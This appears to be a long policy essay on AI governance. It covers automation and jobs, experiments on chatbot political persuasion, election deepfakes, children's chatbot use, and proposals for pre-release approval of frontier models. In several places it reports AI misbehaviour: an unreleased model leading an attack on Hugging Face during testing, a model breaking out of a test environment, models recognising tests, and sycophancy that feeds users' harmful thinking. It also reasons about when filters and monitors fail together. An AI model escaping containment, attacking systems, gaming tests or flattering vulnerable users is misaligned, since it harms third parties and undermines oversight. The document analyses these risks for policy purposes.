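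A slower problem is that tax revenue may fall if AI shifts income from wages to capital. Suppose a government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. If labor's share falls from 60% to 50%, revenue drops from 24% to 22.5% of national income. The economy would have to grow by about 7% to make up the loss, at a time when more people might need help. Governments could tax capital more, but it moves abroad more easily than workers do. In 2017 South Korea reduced a tax break for companies that invest in automation, while the European Parliament rejected a tax on robots. A tax on automation is even harder to design for AI, because nobody can say how many workers a software subscription replaces.

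Existing support is better suited to people who are laid off than to people who are never hired. Unemployment insurance in the United States generally requires a work history, so graduates who can't find a first job get nothing from it. Singapore has given citizens aged 40 and over extra credits for retraining since 2024, which would help the older workers in the Goldman Sachs research but not the young ones in the payroll data. Retraining also depends on knowing which skills will still be in demand when the course ends.

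American lawmakers have concentrated on gathering information. Since 2025, New York has asked companies that file notice of a mass layoff whether automation was a cause. In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed that large companies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, along with positions they leave unfilled because of AI. Counting unfilled positions would address the biggest omission in the layoff figures, but companies would still decide which layoffs and unfilled positions to attribute to AI.

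The case for waiting is stronger here than in cybersecurity. Goldman Sachs wrote in August that AI's effects were still "limited to a narrow set of industries and workers" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs*). A tax on automation could discourage investments that companies need to make before productivity rises. A government that acted on the American payroll study alone might also spend heavily on what turned out to be an ordinary hiring slump.

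Waiting is riskier if employers delay job cuts until a recession, because officials would then have only months to build what normally takes years. Governments could also use conditional rules here, as the United States already does by extending unemployment benefits in states where unemployment passes a set level. The choice of trigger matters because the unemployment rate can fall when people leave the workforce, as it did nationally in November. Under a rule tied to that rate, the drop would have counted as an improvement.

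## Information integrity: persuasion, deepfakes and trust

The unemployment rate can mislead officials, but they don't have even an imperfect equivalent for information integrity, or how well the public can tell fact from falsehood. Bengio complained in Geneva that companies hardly consider it when they design their systems. AI can damage it in four ways:

- People can use AI to make false content, including deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people.
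- A chatbot can persuade people one at a time and adjust its arguments to their replies. It can do this with true statements as well as false ones.
- A politician can dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake. Researchers call this advantage the "liar's dividend".
- One operator can invent many people who all agree, so that a rare opinion looks common. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this "synthetic consensus".

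Researchers have measured persuasion in large experiments. For the rest, the evidence is mostly counts and individual cases.

### What the persuasion experiments found

The largest experiments come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, they recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom and had 19 language models argue with them about 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The persuasive effect is the difference between their average final rating and that of a control group. GPT-4o's effect was 41% larger in conversation than through a 200-word message it wrote, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

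The best-known result from Hackenburg and colleagues is that extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%. In the training method that worked, a second model learned to predict which replies change minds, then chose the best of at least 12 candidates at each turn. The 51% is a best case, apparently for a small open model whose persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, and the reported averages are lower.

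| Change | Effect before | Gain in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the most persuasive replies, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Telling the model to argue with facts | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
| Ten times more computing power in training | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Choosing the most persuasive replies, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| Tailoring arguments to the person | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

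The small gain from tailoring is surprising, because much of the worry about AI propaganda is about messages designed for each voter. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one.

The UN Panel wrote that prompting added "another 27%" to the gain from training, which makes the two gains sound cumulative, but the researchers measured them in separate comparisons. They estimated that combining every persuasive feature would produce an effect of 15.9 points, 69% above the average of 9.4.

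The Panel's most striking figure, a shift of up to 25 percentage points among "opposition voters", is easy to misread. David Rand, one of the researchers, used that phrase in a statement reproduced in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). The preprint reports a shift of 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed with a policy statement. They did not necessarily support a rival party, and the study did not measure votes. The 26.5-point shift was for the most persuasive combination of features, and the average across all conditions was 15.2 points.

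Models persuaded people best by making factual claims, many of which were wrong. The most persuasive combination made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16.0%. That is six or seven false claims per conversation instead of about one. The false claims don't seem to be why the models were persuasive, though. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive. A plausible explanation for the inaccuracy is that a model required to supply many facts soon runs out of reliable ones.

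*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on how conversations with AI models affected about 6,500 people's views of candidates in real elections. Before the 2024 US presidential election, a model that argued for Kamala Harris on policy moved Trump supporters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. A model that argued for Trump moved Harris supporters 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the shifts were about 10 points, possibly because fewer voters there had fixed opinions of the candidates. When the models argued without facts, their effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Models that argued for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries.

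### What the laboratory leaves out

Outside a study, people discuss politics with a chatbot only if they want to. The British participants were paid, and those in the election experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia pointed out. Hackenburg's team doubts that many people would choose to have long, fact-filled political discussions with a chatbot. Vargiu and Nai, in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, add that real voters hear many competing messages and can ignore any of them. Argyle, in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, considers the models effective but not extraordinary persuaders.

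Professional video advertisements shift opinions on policy by about 4.5 points, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can Chatting With an AI Bot Shift Our Political Beliefs*. A fact-filled chatbot conversation had roughly twice that effect in the British experiments, but an advertisement reaches people who never asked to see it. A rough estimate of the effect on a whole electorate is

average shift = share of voters who have the conversation × immediate effect × share of the effect that lasts

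If 5% of voters have a conversation that moves them 10 points, and 40% of the effect lasts until election day, average opinion shifts by 0.2 points. Rival campaigns would also partly offset each other's effects.

If the persuasion comes from a chatbot that half the electorate already uses, the same calculation gives 2 points. The chatbot's developer controls it, rather than any campaign, and governments may influence it indirectly. The Panel cites a study of 37 countries in which language models gave more favorable ratings to countries with tighter government control of the media, perhaps because state media had entered the training data. A slight bias in a popular assistant might therefore matter more than a campaign's own bots, and it would be much harder to notice.

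### Deepfakes in real elections

The Panel reports that researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Thirty of those countries held elections in that period or had them planned for 2024. The count includes only the deepfakes that someone noticed, and it doesn't show whether any of them changed a vote.

In one American case, robocalls used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people not to vote in a primary. The Federal Communications Commission used an existing law to fine the consultant behind the calls $6 million in September 2024, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges the following June.

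The Panel states in its main findings that deepfakes have heavily influenced elections, but it is more cautious in its case studies. Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the 2024 presidential election because of digital interference, the first decision of its kind in European history. The evidence the Panel describes concerns what TikTok promoted, not deepfakes. Test accounts reportedly saw several times more content supporting one candidate than a rival. TikTok disputed this, and the legal dispute over the annulment continues. If the interference came through TikTok's recommendations, a ban on deepfakes would not have prevented it. The annulment also harmed voters nobody had misled, because it cancelled their votes too.

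AI was much more visible in the US midterms of November 2026. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material, most of it undisclosed, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Walker (2026), in *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads*, reported that most of the ads came from Republican campaigns and showed Democratic opponents in invented scenes. If the $137 million was spent on the same 220 ads, campaigns spent an average of about $600,000 on each. AI has made fakes cheap to produce but has not lowered the cost of airtime.

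Some of the ads were closer to caricature than forgery. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) mentions a board game with a "Death to America" card. Nobody has yet measured the ads' effect on the vote. Democrats, their main targets, still won both houses of Congress, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026). They might have won by more without the ads.

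In a better-hidden Iranian operation, operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world. Some outlets published them. OpenAI detected and stopped the effort, according to Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). A reader who saw the same claim under several of the invented reporters' names could have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

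Some people think the fears about elections have been overstated. Experts had warned that 2024 would be the "first AI election", according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), but nobody has shown that AI decided the American result. The skeptics argue that lies were already easy to make up, that most voters in a national election have made up their minds, and that propagandists have more trouble getting attention than producing material.

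The record so far mostly fits that view for national elections. But a successful covert operation would not appear in the record, and voters have weaker opinions in smaller contests. Lin's team also tested a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, where the AI moved strong opponents by almost 15 points, nearly four times the shift among Trump supporters. The danger may be greatest in local elections and referendums, which attract the fewest researchers and fact-checkers.

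### When real evidence looks fake

Counting deepfakes can't measure the liar's dividend, because a politician can call a recording fake even if nobody has made a deepfake. Suppose voters know only that R incriminating videos are real and F are fake. The chance that a given video is real is

R / (R + F)

If there is one fake for every 99 real videos, a given video has a 99% chance of being real, and a claim that it is fake sounds absurd. With one fake for every two real videos, the chance falls to 67%, and supporters of the person shown have a respectable reason to believe the denial. Whether people believe a denial depends on how common they think deepfakes are, so frequent warnings can help liars even when fakes are rare.

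Chatbots may not help voters identify deepfakes. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026. Most could not identify AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made the material themselves, Ahmed wrote. Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026) describes tests in which several chatbots also produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox. But the Brennan Center found that chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories. This finding and OpenAI's action against the Iranian operation suggest that Bengio was too harsh when he said companies hardly consider information integrity.

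### Children and emotional attachment

Bengio also worries about how chatbots affect children and about people falling in love with chatbots. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so training a chatbot on their preferences can lead to sycophancy, where the chatbot flatters users and confirms whatever they believe.

The Panel estimates that at least 24% of American adults use chatbots for therapy or companionship. In the short term, chatbots can reduce loneliness about as much as human contact does. But the Panel cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and it warns that sycophancy can encourage paranoid or suicidal thinking in vulnerable people.

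The Panel's summary links sycophancy to "documented deaths". The deaths are real, but the chatbots' role in them is an allegation in lawsuits. In September 2025, Megan Garcia told a US Senate subcommittee that a chatbot had drawn her 14-year-old son into an intense fantasy relationship before he took his own life. She said that when he told it about his severe distress, it neither suggested professional help nor alerted anyone. Causation is difficult to establish because people in distress may be more likely to seek out a chatbot, but a product that fails to direct a suicidal child to help is badly designed whether or not it contributed to a death.

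Sexual deepfakes of children are better documented than deaths caused by chatbots or elections stolen using AI. The Panel estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images manipulated into sexual deepfakes. Children and women are far more often the victims of deepfakes than politicians are, though most of the debate is about politicians.

Some schools have acted on their own. In a European survey that the Panel cites, 38% of schools set rules for AI use and 16% banned it. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) reported that the two largest US school districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban applies to elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students. Neither district can stop a child from talking to a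 chatbot at home, where emotional attachment is more likely to form.

The bans make more sense as a way to protect learning, but the design of the tool matters. In an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved results in mathematics practice by 48%, but its users did worse on a later test without it. A total ban would also remove a version that gave hints instead of answers, which improved practice results by 127% and did less harm to later test results.

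### Strategies, labels and free speech

As evidence that governments are behind on disinformation, the Panel cites a survey of 23 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The survey found that national strategies against it were the exception. The relevant chapter of the OECD's *Facts not Fakes* lists 24 countries, nine of which had such a strategy. But governments answered the survey in 2023, before the main persuasion experiments took place. Some countries without a separate strategy, including Germany, dealt with disinformation in their national security plans, and 54% of those surveyed had a body to coordinate their response. The survey supports a claim about how governments were organized in 2023, but it is weak evidence about how they handle AI now.

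China's rules on labeling AI-generated content took effect in September 2025, and those in the EU's AI Act followed in August 2026. In the EU, companies that offer AI generators must mark their output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated, and anyone who publishes a deepfake must generally disclose that it is artificial. Satire and art need only lighter disclosure, and generators already on the market got a few extra months to add the marks. The United States has no federal rule on AI in politics, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (Dale Leal, 2026).

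Labels mainly help with honest users. Someone who wants to deceive voters can use an open model and leave out the label, and viewers used to labels may trust the unlabeled fake more. Labels also do little against persuasion. Many participants in Lin's experiments changed their minds even though they knew they were talking to an AI meant to persuade them.

Stricter rules soon conflict with free expression. In 2024 a federal judge blocked most of a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video about Harris sued. Even governments that want to act may not want to decide what is true. The Dutch strategy states that fact-checking is not primarily the government's job, except where national security, public health or stability is at stake. The delay in this area is therefore partly deliberate, and faster lawmaking would not remove the reason for it.

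### Rules for systems instead of posts

Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair on the UN Panel, thinks AI was spreading lies before chatbots. She told Kawamori that social media used "the first generation of AI", which "pushed lies faster", because posts full of fear, anger and hate spread most widely. "If you can't tell fact from fiction, you cannot have a democracy", she said. On this view, deleting individual lies is futile while the system keeps promoting new ones.

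The Panel's report therefore calls for a shift from moderating content to regulating how systems target people and amplify messages. This comes close to a policy recommendation, although the Panel is not supposed to prescribe policy. Such rules would spare officials from judging whether each post is true. They would also fit the Romanian case better than a deepfake ban, if the platform's recommendations were to blame.

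The main objection is that choosing what to promote is also a form of expression. The US Supreme Court indicated in 2024 that the First Amendment protects many of the choices platforms make when they arrange users' feeds. A government that could order changes to those feeds could also hide its critics' posts without deleting them. This worry is more than theoretical, because the Panel has itself presented evidence that state control of the media may already affect language models.

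Persuasive design is also hard to separate from useful design. Chatbots in the British study persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information, which is also why people consult chatbots. The same ability can correct false beliefs. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand used conversations with an AI to reduce belief in conspiracy theories. Rules for large companies would not cover everyone who can build a persuasive chatbot, because a small model that anyone can download became at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o after extra training.

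A narrower rule could require large companies to let independent researchers test how their systems rank political content and how accurate their chatbots remain when users ask for persuasive arguments. Researchers could then check for bias that outsiders can now only suspect, without officials having to decide what people may say.

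## Making developers prove safety before release

Bengio's main remedy is pre-deployment approval, which would require developers to show that a system is safe before releasing it. This would reverse the usual rule that a company may sell a product until someone shows it is dangerous.

Drugs and planes are the best examples of proving safety before release among the products Bengio compared with AI. Cars are a weaker example, at least in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government checks afterwards.

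### How a drug gets approved

An American drug company has to show that its product works and is acceptably safe. It first tests the drug on cells and animals, then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to let it test the drug on people. The FDA has 30 days to block the trial. A few dozen volunteers usually take the drug first, then up to several hundred patients, and finally hundreds or thousands. In the largest trials, researchers normally assign patients at random to the drug or to a placebo or older treatment, so the company can attribute a difference in results to the drug.

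The company then hands over its data. The FDA's own doctors and statisticians redo much of the analysis, and inspectors visit the factories. A standard review takes about ten months after the agency accepts the application. The FDA asks whether the benefits outweigh the risks for particular patients with a particular condition. If the evidence is inconclusive, the drug stays off the market.

Trials miss rare side effects. If a drug seriously harms one patient in 10,000, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 74% chance of including no such case. Companies therefore have to keep reporting serious side effects after approval, and the FDA can add warnings or withdraw the drug. Merck pulled the painkiller Vioxx from sale in 2004, five years after approval, when a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes.

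### How an airliner gets certified

An aircraft manufacturer must show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that its design meets a long list of published standards. A wing, for example, must withstand 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service. A failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which engineers take to mean less than once in a billion flight hours.

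Nobody can test for that directly. By the 3/n rule for trials without a failure, the manufacturer would need three billion flawless hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each would take a thousand years to fly them. Engineers calculate the risk from the parts instead. If two systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, the chance that both fail in the same hour is

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

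or one in ten billion. This works only if the failures are independent, so the manufacturer also has to show that a single fire or software error can't disable both systems.

The FAA lets authorized employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking. The Boeing 737 MAX showed the danger of this. Boeing had certified the plane as an update of a 1960s design, and FAA officials did not fully understand its new flight-control software, which relied on one sensor at a time. Two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The FAA then grounded the plane for 20 months, which it could do because regulators know where every airliner is.

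### A safety case for an AI model

Many researchers prefer the safety case because AI has no equivalent of the FAA's list of standards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required one for every offshore oil installation after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. The operator decides how to make the argument, and the regulator checks it for flaws.

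A developer that wants to release a coding agent might claim that it won't cause a major cyberattack. The simplest argument is that the agent couldn't carry one out, even after experts spent weeks training it to try. Developers of frontier models can no longer rely on this argument for hacking. The developer could instead argue that its safeguards would stop an attack, and pay outside specialists to try to defeat them. Or it could argue that the agent would never attempt an attack on its own, but that requires evidence about the agent's goals, which nobody yet knows how to produce reliably.

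The argument about safeguards can be put in numbers. If criminals make 1,000 serious attempts a year, a filter stops all but one in 1,000 of them, and a monitor misses one in 100 of the rest, the expected number of successful attacks is

1,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.01 a year

or about one a century. But if the trick that gets past the filter also fools the monitor, the monitor adds nothing and the figure rises to one a year. An examiner would concentrate on this assumption of independence, as aircraft engineers do. It is harder to defend for AI because the filter and the monitor are often language models with similar training.

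### Where the comparison breaks down

Regulators have no agreed measure of when an AI model is safe enough. Under the July draft of the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the test would be whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for the model's benefits to outweigh it. That resembles the FDA's test, but a patient who takes a drug receives both the benefit and the risk, whereas an AI company's customers could benefit while strangers bear the risk. Bengio told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that even a 1% chance of something going "really, really bad" is unacceptable to him. Someone who expects AI to cure most diseases might accept that chance, and neither could cite a trial that settles the disagreement.

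The FDA approves a drug for a particular condition, but people use an AI model for almost anything. Lawmakers can avoid this problem by covering only a short list of disasters instead of every use. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the July version of the FRONTIER Act covers help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and escape from its developer's control. A single incident must threaten at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage. Unemployment, political persuasion and children's attachment to chatbots are outside that definition. Even a strict approval law that used it would therefore leave out much of what Bengio complained about in Geneva.

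AI models also change much faster than drugs. At the rate the UN Panel reports, agents' time horizon grows about 4.5-fold during a ten-month review. A developer can also give an approved model new tools or more computing time per task, so the regulator has to decide which changes require a new safety case. The 737 MAX shows the danger of treating an important change as a routine update.

When a model can recognize tests, a safety case can't depend only on its good behavior during them, though the tests still have some use.

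Requiring approval only at release may be too late. An unreleased model led the attack on Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing it. Drug law handles this problem better than most AI proposals do, because a company needs permission for its first experiment on people, long before it sells the drug. A similar rule for AI could require proof of containment before a company tests a model's hacking skills with reduced safeguards. In CEOInterviews' transcript, Bengio asks for proof before developers "do something that could be harming people", which covers dangerous experiments as well as releases.

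Approval of an open-weight model is final, and users can remove its safeguards, so the developer would have to show that the model is safe without them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have required government testing of any model above a set amount of computing power before it went on the market. Publishing a model's weights would have counted as a release.

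### Guardrails and innovation

Bengio answers people who fear for innovation by saying that planes, cars and drugs all came from it. These examples show that regulated industries can innovate, but not how much more they would have produced with lighter rules. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated that a 1962 law requiring American drug companies to prove that their products worked had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. The number also fell in Britain, so the law may not explain the whole decline.

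Thalidomide shows the benefit of requiring proof of safety before release. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to approve the drug in 1960 because she found the safety data inadequate. She did not have to prove that it was dangerous, and at the time she couldn't have. Thousands of babies in other countries were born with malformed limbs after their mothers took it.

American supporters of approval mostly argue from distrust of the companies. Senator Adam Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, wrote that Congress had let technology companies regulate themselves on social media and had failed. Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI (2026), joined Consumer Reports, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and others in a letter asking Senate leaders for binding government safety standards, mandatory independent audits, and more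 examination of models before both internal use and release. Celeste Maloy, a Republican congresswoman from Utah, made a milder case. She said companies should "show they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use, in a press release from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

### What the American proposals would require

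The Trump administration already reviews some models before release, on a voluntary basis. Its June 2026 executive order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to ML Strategies, a lobbying firm. But that same month the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, and members of Congress from both parties asked what legal authority and criteria it had used (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*, 2026). In August five Democratic senators complained that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). Developers therefore face some of the uncertainty of an approval system without published rules for gaining approval.

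Five proposals from late 2026 would replace this arrangement. None of them is law.

| Proposal | Condition for release | Who examines the model | Power to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Approval | Independent verifiers | Government can refuse approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Meeting government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce Secretary can block release |
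| FRONTIER Act (revised) | No binding federal safety standard | Independent verifiers | Government can block a dangerous model |
| Anthropic's circulated bill | No approval | Evaluators who need no license | Government must convince a court |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Superintelligence and listed "precursor" systems illegal | A new federal department | Permanent ban |

The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December, comes closest to what Bengio described. Under the bill, a company would not be allowed to release a model if the evidence of its safety was inconclusive. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime and think it would in effect formalize the administration's current practice.

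Unlike drug approval, the FRONTIER Act would probably allow a model's release when the evidence on its safety was inconclusive. The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use only after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could demand a quick hearing at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

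Officials would still have learned a great deal under the July bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, points out that three of the four kinds of incident that developers would have to report need not involve harm. A model that broke out of its test environment would probably count. The Hugging Face attack would therefore have been reportable, but the government could hardly have used the emergency power, because nothing suggests that the attack threatened 50 lives or $1 billion in property.

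Coverage is another weakness. The July bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and required continuous outside assessment only for companies with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Officials could raise these thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If a model below the thresholds became dangerous, Congress might have to act again.

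Under the SAFE AI Act draft, evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which goes further than MONITOR. Officials could also limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of the work. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let officials ban fully automated AI research. Bengio has asked for something similar. He told Wiblin that using an untrusted AI to design the next generation is "the most crazy, dangerous bet". The draft's main weakness is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, enough time for agents' time horizon to grow about 15-fold at the UN Panel's rate. The emergency powers would begin almost immediately.

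Anthropic's bill is the weakest form of approval among the five. The government would have to show a court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

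Even people who want federal AI rules disagree about whether those rules should override state laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that a Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. The lawyer Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged another proposal, the Great American AI Act, the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it would override state AI laws.

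The ban that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September would apply even to developers with excellent evidence of safety. *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reported that the bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected to the bill's breadth in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026), since the bill would also outlaw systems with listed precursor traits.

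### Cost, incumbents and expertise

Some of the industry's complaints are about cost. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quoted a critic of the "aggressive auditing regime" and data-sharing duties in the draft that became the FRONTIER Act. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor, replied that the bill covers only a "handful of companies", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). These companies should be able to afford the fees. If an assessment cost $50 million, it would be 0.5% of the $10 billion in spending that puts a developer in the bill's top tier. Waiting to release a model could cost far more, especially if a rival released its own in the meantime.

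Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI policy group Fathom, objects to rigid rules more than to oversight. Writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work", he said in a statement that Capitol Releases reproduced. He wants independent verifiers to compete and to be accountable for real-world outcomes. Safety cases partly address his worry about rigidity, because the law can specify what a developer has to show without prescribing how.

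Yann LeCun raised a more cynical objection in 2023, when he accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, meaning rules that would protect their companies from competition. OpenAI was openly advocating licenses for powerful models at the time, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. High thresholds reduce this danger by exempting small firms, but a growing company would face the full burden just as it became a serious competitor. A strict rule would hurt open-weight developers most, because they can't rely on safeguards that users can remove. Anthropic's bill doesn't require approval, which is some evidence against the simplest form of LeCun's charge, since a company that wanted to use approval to keep out rivals would presumably have asked for it.

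Regulators' lack of expertise is a harder problem. The Institute for Security and Technology warns in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that a release requirement would be only as strong as the agency behind it, in this case the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). But the institute counts only about five frontier labs and thinks the government might assess them faster and more independently than a new private industry could. The number of people needed may be manageable. If five labs each released four major models a year, and each review took a team 11 weeks, as METR's work at Anthropic did, five teams could handle all 20 reviews. It would be harder to find five teams with METR's skills on government salaries.

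More staff would not fill the gaps in the science of safety testing. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* begins its case for private verifiers by acknowledging that the necessary tests don't exist and that nobody can say how much testing is enough to call a system safe. It concludes that private firms could develop the tests faster than an agency. Supporters of approval could cite the lack of tests as a reason to hold back the most dangerous models until tests exist, while opponents could cite it as a reason not to require proof that nobody can provide.

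### Liability, insurance, auditors and disclosure

Governments could let companies decide whether to release a model and make them pay for the consequences. The SAFE AI Act draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face might then recover its losses without showing which of OpenAI's decisions was careless. The Institute for Security and Technology regards liability for severe harms as the backstop that would give other duties force, but notes that the framework it reviewed reduced liability to a single principle and left the workable standard for later.

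Compulsory insurance covers damage beyond what the company itself could pay and brings in an insurer with its own money at stake. If the chance of a disaster in a given year is p and the damage is L, the basic premium is

premium = p × L

If p is one in 1,000 and L is $20 billion, the developer pays $20 million a year. If better containment halves p, the developer saves $10 million a year, and the insurer has a reason to check that the containment works. American nuclear operators have had to carry insurance since 1957. They now buy about $500 million of cover for each site and share larger losses through an industry pool, up to a total of roughly $16 billion.

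Nuclear insurers have decades of operating records from similar reactors, but AI insurers would have to estimate the probability of an accident with almost no data. One flaw in a popular model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. The nuclear scheme caps what operators owe, so victims depend on Congress for compensation beyond the cap. And insurance cannot cover human extinction, the outcome Bengio most wants to prevent.

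Licensed auditors could examine a model without deciding whether the company may release it. The July FRONTIER bill would give them access to unredacted records and require them to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. But the developer would choose and pay its auditor, as bond issuers paid the agencies that gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before 2008. To limit this conflict of interest, the bill would give the government control over auditors' licenses and require a yearly report to Congress on whether auditors remain independent of the industry. A regulator could reduce the conflict further by assigning auditors itself.

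Disclosure is the least demanding of these options and has wide support, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks. ARI and its co-signers object that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding standards, because a company can describe a danger accurately and still release the model. Disclosure and liability may well be enough for less capable models, but they are a poor substitute for approval when a single failure could be catastrophic.

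### Scientist AI

Bengio hopes to supply the missing evidence with a different AI design. LawZero's Scientist AI would predict what is likely to happen without having goals of its own. It could then check the actions of ordinary AI agents.

Language models learn by imitating human text and by earning approval for their answers. Bengio thinks that imitation passes on human drives and that approval teaches models to please people. Scientist AI would instead learn to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would separate facts, such as measurements and mathematical proofs, from "communication acts", which record only that somebody said something. If thousands of people write that the Earth is flat, the model would have to explain why they wrote it, and the best explanation is that they are mistaken.

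The guardrail would compare the chance of harm if an agent acts with the chance if it does nothing. The usual way to compare small probabilities is by their log-odds, and the guardrail blocks an action when

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀)) > α

Here p₁ is the chance of harm if the agent acts, p₀ is the chance if it does not, and α is a threshold that people set. If installing a software patch would raise the chance of a serious outage from 0.01% to 0.1%, the difference in log-odds is about 2.3, so the guardrail blocks the patch if α is 2 and allows it if α is 3. With α at 2, it would also allow an action that raised the risk from 30% to 50%, because that difference is about 0.8. The threshold therefore needs as much thought as the predictions. Bengio told the World Economic Forum that people should choose it, as they decide how likely an accident must be before they refuse to build a nuclear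 plant. The guardrail would then apply their choice to an honest estimate of the risk.

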